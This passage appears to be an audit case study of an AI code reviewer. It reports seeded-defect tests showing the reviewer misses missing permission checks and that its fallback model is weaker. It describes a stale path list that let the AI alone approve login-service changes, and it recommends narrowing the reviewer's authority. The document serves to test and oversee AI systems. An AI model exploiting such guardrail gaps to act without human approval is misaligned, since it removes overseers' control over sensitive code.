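Writing the seeded defects takes about 35 minutes each, or 35 hours in total. The sample contains 200 of the 1,460 approvals, including 120 from application code because a mistake there could do the most harm. The evaluator also adds the 16 seeded defects that the AI approved, giving each one to the engineer who didn't write it. At 20 minutes each, the 216 changes take 72 hours to read. Writing and reading therefore use 107 of the two engineers' 140 hours.

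| Test | Result | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded missing permission checks that the AI approved | 13 of 30 (43%) | 27% to 61% |
| Other seeded security flaws that the AI approved | 3 of 30 (10%) | 3% to 26% |
| Controls that the AI blocked | 5 of 60 (8%) | 4% to 18% |
| Sampled application changes with a security defect | 2 of 120 (1.7%) | 0.5% to 6% |
| Sampled dependency updates with a security defect | 0 of 40 | Up to 7% |
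| Sampled test and documentation changes with a security defect | 0 of 40 | Up to 7% |

The reviewer clearly has trouble with missing permission checks. If it were equally good at catching both types of defect, a gap as wide as 13 misses to 3 would occur less than 1% of the time. It stopped the other 17 changes with missing checks but named the missing check in only ten. For the remaining seven, an engineer made only the repairs the reviewer had asked for and resubmitted the changes, and the reviewer approved five. Counting those five and the 13 it missed at first, 18 of the 30 flaws could have reached the product.

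Both defects in the sample were also missing permission checks. At a rate of 1.7%, the AI would approve about ten defective application changes a month. But the engineers found only 12 of the 16 defects seeded in their reading, so they probably missed some real ones. Dividing by 0.75 to correct for this raises the estimate to about 14 a month. The auditors should report this estimate as rough because it is based on only two defects.

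The fallback model approved 24 of the 60 defective changes, compared with 16 for the main model. The fallback missed 11 that the main model caught, and the reverse happened three times. The difference of eight is a little over twice its standard deviation of √14, or 3.7, so the fallback is probably worse. The IT auditor finds that four of 30 decision records don't identify the model, and all four date from hours when the main model was overloaded.

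For the guardrails, the engineers edit a comment in each of the 25 listed folders. In one of them, the change merges with only the AI's approval. The IT auditor writes this up so that someone else could repeat the test:

| Part of the finding | Content |
|---|---|
| Rule | A person must approve every change to the login service |
| What happened | On day 4, an ordinary developer's account merged a comment edit there with only the AI's approval |
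| Cause | The team renamed the folder in August, but the path list still has the old name |
| Consequence | The AI alone has approved 14 changes there since August, which the company counted as ordinary application code |
| Evidence | The test pull request, the version of the path list, and the log of the 14 approvals |
| Repair | Correct the name, and add an automatic check that fails when a listed folder doesn't exist |

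The team corrects the list that afternoon, and a second test confirms the repair. The engineers read all 14 changes and find no defects.

Under the rules from day 1, the auditors recommend narrowing the reviewer's authority. Suspension isn't justified, because the team repaired the path list within a day and the records show which changes the AI approved. The auditors reject the request to add payment code because a missing permission check there could expose customers' payment details.

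In application code, the AI should approve changes only in folders the company has explicitly permitted, such as those for page layout. Last month, this would have sent 240 of the 620 AI-approved application changes to a person, which would have taken about 80 hours at 20 minutes each. Each review request should include an instruction to look for missing permission checks. When the fallback model is running, every change should go to a person.

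The AI can keep approving dependency updates, tests and documentation. Forty clean changes of each kind are too few to show that these approvals are safe, so the company should keep sampling them.

After improving the reviewer's instructions or changing its model, the team can ask for the lost authority to be restored. The auditors then write 60 new permission defects, which the team doesn't see, and the reviewer passes if it approves no more than three. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 10% on such defects would pass about 14% of the time, and one with a rate of 5% would pass about 65% of the time. A good reviewer may therefore need a second attempt, with another 60 new defects.
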